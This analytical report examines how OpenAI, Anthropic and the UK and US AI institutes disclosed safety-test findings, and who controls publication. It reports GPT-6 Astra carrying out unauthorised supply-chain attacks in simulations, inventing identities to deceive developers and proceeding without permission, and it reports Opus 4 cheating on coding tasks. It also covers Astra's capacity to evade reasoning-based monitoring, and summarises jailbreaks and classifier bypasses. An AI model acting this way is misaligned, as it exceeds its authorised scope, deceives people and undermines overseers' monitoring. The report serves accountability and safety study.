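### GPT-6 Astra, as described by OpenAI and by the UK institute

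OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. The card includes UK findings on two newer subjects, alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitorability (how easily people or software can catch it when it does not).

The UK institute built an alignment test around supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system.

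Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet. In some runs it invented identities to deceive software developers, or made useful contributions to a project to win their trust before submitting malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in two of 500 runs.

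Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%) and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%). OpenAI did not make clear what these are percentages of, which matters because the second could be the most worrying figure in the passage.

The main reason for caution is that the test was a simulation. In its written reasoning, Astra frequently considered that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes spotted real inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a simulation. However, according to the passage, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions in earlier security incidents. The institute was running more experiments on the question. In another test, it found no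 instances of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being told to.

On 28 September, the UK institute published its own post on the supply-chain test. Like the card, the post's title and one-sentence summary report that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. The card also gives the counts, the effect of clearer instructions and the doubts about realism.

But the summary also includes AISI's claim that Astra did this "more frequently than previous OpenAI models". The UK passage in the card does not include this claim and compares Astra only with itself under different instructions.

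The missing comparison matters because OpenAI, in the card's overview, described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope". The UK test was about staying within an authorised scope, and Astra did worse on it than earlier OpenAI models. The overview does not mention the UK finding.

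Both results could be correct. OpenAI's evidence included a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Most of those tasks were presumably routine, while the UK institute had set up a situation likely to prompt misbehaviour. Astra may behave better than Sol on routine work and worse when it is stuck on a hard hacking problem.

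It would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI suppressed the comparison. The institute published it 25 days after the card, and may not have tested the older models by launch day. OpenAI also printed UK comparisons that were bad for Astra in the chapter on monitorability:

| UK test of monitorability | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
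| Share of samples in which the model followed an instruction about its written reasoning | 93% | 48% |

Companies monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out before answering. A model that can do more without writing anything down, or can control what it writes, is harder to monitor this way. The UK institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but stressed that it had not tested whether the model did so. The institute had too little time to finish testing Astra as an agent, and the maths result might be inflated if the problems had been in the training data. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI described the UK maths result as an increase of "about an order of magnitude". This slightly overstates a ninefold rise, which suggests that OpenAI was not trying to hide the result.

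A better criticism is that OpenAI did not later add the institute's comparison to the card. The last entry in its log of changes is from 29 September, the day after the institute's post, when the company added an appendix on a new product. The log has no entry for the comparison.

### Seven launch documents compared

The table covers the passages on government testing in seven launch documents. For GPT-6 Astra it covers the chapters on alignment and monitorability.

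| Model | Institute named | What it tested | Any number? | Adverse result? | Institute's words | UK institute's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Both | Not stated | No | No | No findings given | Joint report, November 2024 |
| o1, December 2024 | Both | Not stated | No | No | No findings given | Joint report, December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Both | Weapons, cyber, autonomy | No | No | No findings given | None listed |
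| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Both | Biological safeguards | UK only | Yes, from the UK | Paraphrased | General post on work with both companies, September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Neither | No new government tests before release | No | No | No findings given | Post including alignment tests, November 2025 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Both | US: biology, cyber. UK: cyber, cyber safeguards | UK only, apart from model names | Yes, from the UK | Paraphrased | Post on cyber skills, spring 2026 |
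| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK | Alignment, monitorability | Yes | Yes | Paraphrased | Post on supply-chain attacks, September 2026 |

OpenAI's cards went from reporting no findings in 2024 to reporting detailed and sometimes embarrassing ones in 2026. The three Anthropic documents contain no findings, but they all date from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show whether Anthropic later changed its practice. Every measured result and every adverse result in the table comes from the UK institute.

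None of the passages puts an institute's findings in quotation marks, so it is hard to tell whose judgment a sentence expresses. In the Astra passage, for example, the remark about other companies' models begins "We note" and appears in the middle of a list of the UK institute's findings. "We" could be the institute, giving a government warning about how to read the test, or OpenAI, pointing out its competitors' failures.

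### Speed, context and selection

The best argument for putting government findings in a system card is that people will read them in time. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), whose full headline also called the model "better at hiding", came out the day after the Astra card. The institute's own post on supply-chain attacks appeared more than three weeks later, when many customers would already have been using the model. The joint report on Sonnet had taken even longer to appear.

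A card also gives a finding some context. The Astra card includes the UK results alongside tests by OpenAI and by Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception. In one test, Apollo found that Astra falsified much less data than Sol, but it warned that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way because Astra often remarked that it was being tested. The joint reports of 2024 contained only the institutes' tests and left out what the company had found or fixed.

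*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the ChatGPT Agent card and OpenAI's use of outside red-teamers for "valuable transparency into both capabilities and limitations". The praise is deserved, within limits, because OpenAI mentioned seven universal attacks, which a company that wanted only good publicity would have left out.

The company decides what goes into its system card, and readers usually have nothing to compare it with. *ChatGPT Agent*, written by a man who runs a website that analyses AI companies' safety claims, complains that a claim to meet OpenAI's standard for security controls would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". That complaint is about protection against theft and similar threats, not government tests, but it also applies to OpenAI's statement that it had patched all seven attacks, since outsiders did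 not have the attacks and could not try them.

Selection can also be a matter of emphasis. OpenAI published the UK institute's finding on supply-chain attacks, but deep in a very long document whose overview describes Astra's alignment more favourably. The institute made the same finding the title of its post. Neither choice is dishonest, but the two documents would leave a busy reader with quite different impressions of the model.

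System cards also contain plain mistakes, as documents this long often do. In the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic corrected the rate at which Opus 4 cheated on impossible coding tasks despite an instruction not to, from the 5% given in its previous card to 19%. Anthropic could find that error because it had run the test and held the data. The GPT-5.5 card still has a passage, apparently left over from the previous model's card, in which OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.4 falls below its threshold for AI self-improvement. Any reader can spot that error because the model's name is wrong, but few would notice if OpenAI had miscopied a government score.

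## The September 2025 blog posts on safeguard testing

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a blog post about weaknesses that the two institutes had found in their products. The companies' system cards had covered some of the same testing in a few lines. The posts dealt only with the institutes' findings and disclosed several serious failures, some in products that people were already using.

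### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two projects. The first, with the US institute (CAISI), concerned the security of ChatGPT Agent. The agent can use websites where its user has logged in, so a person who hijacks it can act in the user's name. CAISI's staff studied an early version of the agent and then attacked the released version.

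CAISI's staff found two new vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to pose as the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made these useless. Its staff then found a way to combine the vulnerabilities with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. They told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

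An attack that works half the time is dangerous because, if that rate held outside the test, an attacker who tried it on 100 users would get into about 50 of their sessions.

The second project, with the UK institute, concerned biological misuse as OpenAI's policies define it. Starting in May, UK staff looked for universal jailbreaks that would get past the protections of ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. The rounds of attacks and fixes continued through both launches, and the two teams met about once a week.

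This work produced "more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports". Some led OpenAI to make engineering changes to the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain parts of its *classifiers*, the programs that sort harmful text from harmless text.

OpenAI gave a little more detail about universal jailbreaks that defeated its monitoring and about mistakes in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without alerting the moderation system. The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have caught configuration mistakes of this kind, because the tests covered only the safeguards built into the model.

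### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is mainly about the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. CAISI and AISI tested several versions of the filters on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic listed five "as examples", so they presumably found more.

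| Company | Component | Severity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent, released version | Remote control of a session and impersonation of the user, about half the time | Fixed within one business day |
| OpenAI | Monitoring for biological misuse | Several universal jailbreaks | Monitoring improved |
| OpenAI | Product configuration | Harmful material could pass unnoticed | "A range of improvements" |
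| Anthropic | Early classifiers | Complete bypass of detection | Patched |
| Anthropic | Safeguard architecture | A universal jailbreak | Architecture restructured |
| Anthropic | Detection systems | Classifiers evaded | Detection improved |
| Anthropic | Filtering | Several universal jailbreaks | "Targeted improvements" |
| Anthropic | Safeguards in general | An effective universal jailbreak, produced by an automated system | Work under way |

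The second Anthropic finding is the most important of the five. Anthropic decided that the jailbreak the testers had developed exposed a general weakness in how its safeguards fitted together, so it "fundamentally" restructured them instead of blocking only that jailbreak.

Anthropic did not say how many universal jailbreaks government testers found. Two of the five examples it listed mention one each, and another mentions more than one, so the testers found at least four unless Anthropic described the same jailbreak twice.

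It also attributed the findings only to "government red-teamers", without identifying the institute behind each one. The last example in the list may well have been British work, because AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks in February 2026.

Anthropic also did not say which weaknesses testers found after release. This omission matters more, because attackers can exploit a fault in a live product but not one in an unreleased prototype. Readers cannot tell whether the jailbreak that led to the restructuring worked on the public version of Claude, or for how long.

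In its August system card addendum for Opus 4.1, Anthropic said it had arranged no new government tests before release. A month later, it listed Opus 4.1 among the models on which the institutes had tested Anthropic's filters "prior to deployment". Both statements could be true if the institutes tested the filters on an early copy of the model without assessing the model's own abilities. Anthropic did not explain the apparent discrepancy, and anyone who had read only the August document would have assumed that no government had access to the model before launch.

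Near the end of the list, Anthropic disclosed that the institutes had also helped it find areas where "additional evidence may be needed" to support its *threat models*, its accounts of who might misuse Claude and how. So government experts had apparently found gaps in the company's reasoning about risk as well as in its software. Anthropic did not describe the gaps or report whether it had closed them.

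### What the testers could see

Both companies described the access they gave in much more detail than the results. OpenAI's list of that access covers the UK institute's work on biological misuse, and Anthropic's covers both institutes.

| Access | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models with protections removed | Versions with certain guardrails removed | A range from unprotected to fully protected |
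| Safeguards before release | Prototypes | Prototypes |
| Design information | Non-public details of the safeguards | Architecture, known vulnerabilities and safeguards reports |
| Rules on forbidden content | Internal guidance on biological misuse | Detailed policy, including specific prohibited requests |
| View of the safeguards at work | Written reasoning of the monitoring models | Classifier scores in real time |
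| Protections switched off for testing | Some safeguards, and account bans | Some, through the choice of model versions |

This access lets testers work much faster. A tester who can see a classifier's score learns whether the latest change brought a request closer to getting through, while an outsider usually learns only that the request failed. With an unprotected model, the tester can also compare an answer obtained through a jailbreak with the one the model would have given freely, and so judge whether the jailbreak produced anything useful.

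OpenAI repeated its point from July that real attackers would lack these advantages, but it did not say how many of the dozen or more reports depended on inside information. If most did, the public was in less danger than readers might infer from the total, though any reports that did not depend on it matter more than all the others.

The 2024 report on Sonnet is clearer on this point. US AISI and UK AISI tested the new Sonnet with attacks that were public or that they had developed against the old one, making little or no change to them. UK AISI did not tune any of its attacks on the new model. Readers could therefore infer that an outsider with modest skill could do something similar.

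### Two government pages with no findings

UK AISI published the four-paragraph *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* on 13 September, the day after the companies' posts. The institute wrote that it was "pleased" the companies had "shared insights" into the work, explained why it tests safeguards, and thanked both companies for in-depth access. It named no products or weaknesses and referred readers elsewhere for the details: "Read them on the Anthropic and OpenAI websites."

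NIST published the US page, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), 12 days later. Its three paragraphs open with the president's instruction to CAISI to work with American developers, and they contain no findings either. NIST wrote that the companies had described "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations", and it also referred readers to the companies' websites.

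NIST staff at CAISI broke into a live OpenAI product, and OpenAI fixed the fault a business day later. NIST could have taken credit for this, but it mentioned only that CAISI had worked to "identify security issues". Readers had to go to OpenAI's account to learn what the issues were.

The institutes gave the posts some official backing by linking to them, since they probably would not have sent the public to an account they thought badly wrong. But neither institute said it had checked the posts or agreed with them, and neither published any findings, so readers could not compare the posts with the institutes' own account.

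CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* gave a useful account of both posts but made small mistakes. It reported that OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the ChatGPT Agent faults were unexploitable, but OpenAI had attributed that belief to CAISI. It also listed training data among the things the companies had shared, which neither company had claimed. A reporter would have been more likely to catch these mistakes with a proper government account to consult.

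### Found and fixed

OpenAI and Anthropic described almost every finding in the same order, first the weakness that government testers found and then the company's repair. This order comes from software security, where a researcher reports a flaw privately, the manufacturer fixes it, and the public hears about it afterwards. The UK institute was promoting a similar approach for AI at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported in early September that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, saw promise in bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report flaws, and compared them with the disclosure of vulnerabilities in regular software.

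Companies have good reason to fix a jailbreak before announcing it, since announcing it first would give it to attackers. But reporting a fault only once it is fixed suits some faults better than others. The ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities were partly traditional software bugs, which an engineer can often close for good. A safeguard against jailbreaks has to cope with an endless variety of requests, so blocking one successful attack may do little against the next. Anthropic evidently understood this when it restructured its safeguards. A claim to have fixed this kind of fault needs some evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

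The sentence structure of the posts also makes the failures sound milder. The subject of a sentence about a failure is usually the testers or their attack, as in "CAISI identified two novel security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent". Hardly any sentence takes the form "the safeguard failed", though the company or its safeguards are usually the subject when the posts describe an improvement.

For comparison, the UK institute wrote in the 2024 technical report that the new Sonnet "remains vulnerable to several basic and previously known attacks". The model is the subject of that sentence, and the next sentence doesn't mention a fix. The institutes used slightly softer wording on their 2024 web page, writing in the passive that safeguards "were circumvented", but they also stated that the model gave answers it should not have given.

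OpenAI also praised its product while describing its faults. It wrote that CAISI had thought the vulnerabilities unexploitable "due to security measures in the design of OpenAI's product". This is presumably true, but a government tester would be unlikely to begin an account of how those measures failed that way.

The word "sophisticated" appears three times in OpenAI's post and six times in Anthropic's, describing attackers, jailbreaks, techniques and defences. It makes the testers look skilled and the companies look hard to beat. In 2024 the UK institute described some of the attacks that worked as "basic".

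This change in vocabulary partly reflects a change in the safeguards themselves. The UK institute's later figures on expert effort, discussed below, suggest that the best safeguards had become much harder to defeat. But at least one of the weaknesses on Anthropic's list seems, from the company's description, to have been fairly easy to exploit.

Anthropic wrote that it had "patched" the first weakness. For the third, it claimed that its improved systems could now block the whole class of attack, not only the examples the testers had used. That is the broadest claim in the post, and Anthropic gave no test result to support it. It described the fifth finding as one "which we are using to improve our safeguards", so as of 12 September it had not announced a completed fix for at least one effective universal jailbreak.

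OpenAI describes the UK reports as "triaged", meaning assessed for urgency, which a company can do without fixing the problems. It also says that "some" reports led to one kind of fix and "some" to another, but it never claimed to have resolved them all.

### "UK AISI's view"

Only one passage in the two posts gives an institute's conclusion. Near the end of its account of the biological testing, OpenAI wrote that, in UK AISI's view, the full moderation system had been "substantially strengthened over the course of the collaboration". OpenAI did not put the view in quotation marks, name an official or link to a document in which the institute expresses it.

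UK AISI probably did hold this view. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it wrote that it had seen significant progress in the safeguards of certain AI systems, particularly against biological misuse. But "strengthened" only means better than before. Even greatly improved safeguards can be too weak, and OpenAI did not report whether UK AISI thought the final version was good enough.

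The next sentence in the passage contains an adverse finding that is easy to miss. OpenAI wrote that, towards the end of the testing, finding universal attacks that beat the full system "required sophisticated techniques and a large number of moderation flags". The testers could apparently still find such attacks after months of repairs. This fits with the institute's statement in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. OpenAI could have said more plainly that the UK institute could still defeat all its safeguards, but with much more effort than before.

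The attacks set off many flags, and the passage ends with the inference that monitoring would therefore probably catch a real attacker who tried to develop one, and "eventually result in a ban from the platform". It is unclear whether this is still the institute's view or OpenAI's own.

An earlier document suggests that the argument in the September sentence was OpenAI's. In the GPT-5 system card, published in August, OpenAI reported that the UK institute had found several jailbreaks that got past the model's built-in refusals, and one that got past every layer of protection. OpenAI then added its own comment that creating this last jailbreak would have set off numerous flags, "eventually resulting in a ban from the platform". The September sentence makes nearly the same argument in nearly the same words, but it comes two sentences after the phrase "UK AISI's view", so readers could take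 it as the institute's.

A reader in September could easily have come away believing that a government body had vouched for OpenAI's ability to catch bioweapon makers. It would be a stretch to call this deception, since the institute may well have agreed with the argument, and OpenAI may simply have reused a sentence that someone had already approved.

The UK tests cannot have shown this directly, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for them. The testers could see that their attempts set off flags, but not when OpenAI would have banned the account or how much harmful material an attacker would have obtained before the ban.

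OpenAI had some other evidence for the ban argument. In the July ChatGPT Agent system card, it described sending two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement process. Every active red-teamer in that period ended up in the queue for human review, and staff banned their accounts. OpenAI would have done better to cite that test in September than to rely on the UK institute's name.

### The numbers left out

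OpenAI's figure of roughly 50% for the attack on ChatGPT Agent is the only success rate in either post, and OpenAI did not give the number of attempts. The formula from the o1 report gives a standard error of about 17 percentage points for five successes in ten attempts and about 5 points for 50 in 100. This difference in precision would matter to anyone comparing the attack with a later one, but hardly to a customer, since either result is alarming.

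OpenAI also gave no date for the discovery or the fix. "Within one business day" measures how fast the company responded once it knew about the faults, but users would also want to know how long the faults had been in the product. OpenAI did not say whether it had looked for signs that anyone else had used them.

Neither post includes the number of hours the institutes spent testing. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing, but for other campaigns. Hours are useful because they indicate roughly how much effort an attack takes. A novice with a search engine could manage a jailbreak that takes an expert ten minutes, but not one that takes an expert several weeks.

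Publishing such figures seems to pose little risk, since OpenAI had already done it for private testers. The GPT-5 system card contains these results:

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 red-teamers with PhDs in biology fields | About 380 hours | 46 potential jailbreaks, three with practically useful information |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours | One jailbreak technique that beat some layers; no high-quality answers past all of them |
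| Gray Swan, which runs a red-teaming platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a rate of 0.98% |
| UK institute | Not given | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which beat all layers |
| US institute | Not given | No safeguard result given |

Figures are available for how much effort the private testers put in, but not for the government testers, even though the UK institute found the most serious weaknesses. It is also odd that OpenAI reported no finding from CAISI on GPT-5's safeguards in September, when it described CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in detail. According to the GPT-5 system card, CAISI had evaluated the model's safeguards as well as its abilities.

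The posts also omit success rates after the fixes, which would have been the most useful numbers. OpenAI must have had at least one, because it wrote that it had improved its monitoring by "measuring it against a set of universal jailbreaks" from the UK institute, but it did not publish the result. *chatgpt agent evals and safeguards*, a critical essay on the July system card, identified the same problem, noting that testers had found vulnerabilities and OpenAI had fixed them, "so now it's unclear how hard it is to find vulnerabilities".

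Readers also cannot tell how many cases were unresolved. In August OpenAI wrote that the jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards "is being patched", but it did not mention that jailbreak again in September. It may have been among those OpenAI used to improve its monitoring, or it may still have been unpatched.

The published counts of problems are hard to compare. In July OpenAI reported seven universal attacks. In September it mentioned more than a dozen vulnerability reports without repeating the figure of seven, and one report can cover several attacks or none that is universal. In December Beaumont (2025), the UK institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". All three counts could be correct, but outsiders could not combine them into a total.

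In December 2025, UK AISI published the kind of figures on expert effort that the September posts lacked. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems that came out six months apart. UK AISI staff needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the first, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to develop a new one for the second. This is strong evidence that safeguards can improve. But the report did not name either system. It called the second "Model B", so a customer could not tell whether it was Claude, ChatGPT or something else.

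### The Sonnet finding set beside the posts

The government institutes described a similar failure in 2024, when they reported that people could routinely get past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's built-in safeguards.

| Item | Sonnet, 2024 | OpenAI's post, 2025 | Anthropic's post, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The two institutes | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Target | Safeguards built into the model | The live agent, and the full set of biological safeguards | Jailbreak filters, in several versions |
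| Test questions | Named sets, most of them at least partly public | Not described | Not described |
| Result without an attack | Given | Not given | Not given |
| Success rates | Given for each main attack | One, for the agent | None |
| Testers' hours | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Limits of the test | Discussed at length | Testers had advantages that attackers lack | Not discussed |
| Institute's conclusion | In its own words | One paraphrase | None |
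| Remedy | None mentioned | Given for most findings | Given, one still under way |

In their 2024 report, US AISI and UK AISI said that the UK institute's main attack made Sonnet comply with harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection 77.8% of the time on a single attempt. When the testers had five attempts at each request, Sonnet complied at least once with 97.8% of them. On the UK institute's private set of criminal requests, the figures were 71.8% and 85.3%. When Sonnet worked as an agent, a simple attack raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

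The UK institute also tested whether its main attack made Sonnet less capable, since a jailbroken model that gives nonsensical answers poses little threat. The attack barely lowered Sonnet's score on hard but harmless science questions, from 60.6% without it to 60.1% with it.

The US institute instead had an AI grader score each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help). Without an attack, 98% of answers scored 1, but under each of four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5. The grader was imperfect, and the institute had calibrated it on only 50 answers marked by people, but readers could look at the scoring rules and object to them.

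The institutes published both favorable and unfavorable results for Anthropic, though a company might have been tempted to leave out the unfavorable ones. One UK attack worked on 53% of requests to the old Sonnet within 20 attempts, but on only 19% of requests to the new one. Another attack's success rate on a single attempt rose from 25% on the old model to 35.7% on the new one.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies because the two kinds of testing had different aims. In 2024 the institutes measured a fixed model, while in 2025 they helped improve safeguards that changed from week to week. Customers would have learned little about the September product from a success rate measured in May. The testers could still have measured the final version, but if they did, neither company published the result.

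The 2024 report also has gaps. It doesn't give the number of hours needed to construct a jailbreak. The US institute listed this among the report's shortcomings, saying that future tests should do better at "accounting for the time and information needed to construct a jailbreak". The report also doesn't include what Anthropic planned to do about the failures, which the posts cover much better.

UK AISI had already published advice on what a full account should include. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommended that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, document the evidence, use outsiders to gather or review it, and test again regularly. The paper also described publishing the resulting argument, with sensitive parts removed if necessary, as valuable.

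By this standard, the posts do well on outside testing and repeated testing. They do badly on the first point because neither company stated a level of protection that its safeguards had to reach, so nobody can judge whether they passed. The institute meant its advice for complete safety assessments, not blog posts, and OpenAI's system cards come closer to it. But there was no fuller public account of the institutes' work with Anthropic.

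### More than the institutes had published

Despite the posts' faults, the public learned far more about these products from them than from either government. In September 2025, the institutes' websites did not mention that an attacker could have taken over a ChatGPT Agent session, or that a single finding had caused Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. Each company disclosed failures in its own product that were embarrassing enough to make headlines.

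The companies could also report things that the institutes could not easily have reported alone. Only OpenAI knew which teams had changed what in response to a UK report, and only Anthropic could explain why it had restructured a system instead of patching it. The details of access are useful to other developers and to other governments that want to set up similar testing. Anthropic encouraged more companies to work with the institutes and share their lessons.

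The repairs also benefited the public, regardless of who described them. After the July system card, Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* called the UK work the first case its writer knew of where a government body had directly made a model safer. The September posts added a US example that affected ordinary users even more directly. CyberScoop noted that some experts worried at the time that both governments were losing interest in technical safeguards, but the posts were good evidence that the work was continuing.

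The institutes could still have published a page of their own findings alongside the companies' accounts of the repairs, with the attacks anonymised as they had been for Sonnet. In 2026 the UK institute itself reported its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted.

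## What is known about who could change or block the text

Neither the governments nor the companies appear to have published the testing agreements, which would probably show whether OpenAI or Anthropic could block a government report. The public has a few announcements, ministers' answers in Parliament, a survey of AI companies and some contract terms that OpenAI has disclosed. This evidence weakens several explanations for the September 2025 posts but doesn't prove any of them.

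Control over a text involves four separate powers: deciding whether to publish, choosing what to include, *prior review* and *final approval*. A tested company with prior review can read the draft, point out errors or secrets, and ask for changes. Final approval is the right to stop publication, so a company that has it can insist on changes. A newspaper, for instance, might let a company check the technical facts in an article while the editor alone decides whether to print it.

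### The agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced a memorandum of understanding with each company. NIST wrote that the agreements would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provide for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to send the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST did not mention publication, so the announcement does not show whether the institute could publish its findings or whether a company could read, alter or stop a report.

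US law allows federal laboratories to keep some results of cooperative research with companies confidential for a time. But NIST has not published anything showing that the August 2024 memoranda were cooperative research agreements, so it is unclear whether that law applied to the test findings.

The UK government has published the memorandums that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed with each company, but neither covers the publication of test results. Both are mainly about economic growth and the use of AI in public services. The earlier one, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), has a single sentence on the UK institute, in which the two sides agree to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025),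 from July, raises the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information.

Both memoranda end by stating that they are voluntary, not legally binding and "without prejudice to any binding agreements". The quoted phrase is standard legal wording that allows for separate contracts on testing but doesn't indicate their terms. Such contracts very likely exist, since a company would be reckless to hand over an unreleased model without a promise of confidentiality. Nobody appears to have obtained a testing agreement through a freedom-of-information request in either country.

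### What the UK institute has promised to publish

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) called itself "an independent evaluator" and wrote that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It did not explain who decides what counts as proprietary. This is an ordinary confidentiality rule if the institute decides, but if the company does, it has a partial veto, because it could call an awkward finding proprietary.

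Only a small share of the institute's tests led to named public results in the early years. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote that it had evaluated 16 models and could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. By October 2025 the total was over 30, according to a minister's answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Together, the two joint reports had named five models, three of them only as reference models.

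Ministers have been even more guarded than the institute. In January 2026 the government was asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and two other companies. It replied that it does not give "a running commentary" on such access because of "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute aims to publish results "where possible".

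The government treated the mere fact of access as sensitive, which is odd because OpenAI and Anthropic had been announcing it in their system cards since 2024. The most likely reason is that officials regard this as the company's information, which only the company may disclose. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* supports this explanation. It describes code names for each main company and each pre-deployment test, and special handling for commercially sensitive material.

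### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

The clearest evidence of a company veto comes from OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about outside testing of its o3 model. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, published the answers. OpenAI named both government institutes among the testers. It wrote that results from testing before release were under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) or required "prior approval", but that evaluators could publish without its approval if they ran their tests independently on a released model.

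The form included a request to explain any differences in terms between evaluators, but OpenAI did not say which terms applied to whom. Read literally, its answer means that it could block a government's pre-deployment findings, but it may have been describing only its contracts with private groups.

OpenAI's November 2025 blog post, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, gives some support to that reading. It lists OpenAI's work with the two institutes separately from its "third party assessments", and the contract excerpts at the end concern those assessments. The excerpts refer to the tester as a "Supplier", which would be an unusual term for a government body.

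The excerpts show that OpenAI has a strong veto over publication. The tester may publish research only if it is non-commercial, contains none of OpenAI's confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes anything the tester produces with a model that is not public on the planned publication date, and the definition covers "versions and snapshots" of models. Testers often work on early versions that never go on sale, so their results could remain confidential after OpenAI releases the finished product.

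According to one excerpt, the terms of the contract are also confidential, so a tester who signed it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI had approved the report.

Anthropic's terms seem looser, though less is known about them. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 summary covering Claude Sonnet 4.5 recorded that outside evaluators could publish "after company review/possible redaction" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). On that wording, the company could delete passages but not suppress a whole report. The UK institute is one of only two outside evaluators listed for the model, so the terms may well have applied to it, though the summary does not state this directly. The summary also covers a later model than those in the September post.

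### Who held which power

| Channel | Whether to publish | What to include | Prior review | Final approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reports, 2024 | The institutes, as far as anyone has disclosed | The institutes, whose staff wrote the reports | Companies saw initial findings; no evidence on drafts | Not disclosed |
| System cards | The developer | The developer; OpenAI says it agrees some excerpts with the tester | OpenAI says it shows summaries to the tester; Anthropic's practice is not known | OpenAI claims "the final say"; Anthropic presumably has it |
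| Developer posts, 2025 | The developer | The developer | Not disclosed | Presumably the developer |
| UK pooled results | The UK institute | The UK institute | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Press reports | The news outlet | The news outlet | None known | The news outlet |
| Unpublished findings | Usually not disclosed | None | None | Usually not disclosed |

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shares any summary in a system card with the evaluator before release. If this practice extends to governments, it gives a government tester the chance to catch a mistake but not the power to remove a misleading sentence. The institute's form also included an answer that commits a company in advance to printing the tester's own report without redactions, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI chose and OpenAI did not.

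The UK institute had its own page ready the day after the September 2025 posts, so it must have known about them in advance or learned of them very quickly. OpenAI's post also refers to "UK AISI's view", which suggests some contact over the wording. Neither fact shows that the institute read a full draft, let alone that it could have blocked one.

There is better evidence about who wrote the joint reports. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that their staff reviewed the results and "prepared a report on their findings". The UK's AI Security Institute has explained that its staff usually draft and approve the form of a report, including the kinds of headline statements they expect to make, before they get access to the model. If they did this for Sonnet and o1, they settled much of each report's structure before they had any results, which would have left the companies little room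 to shape the text.

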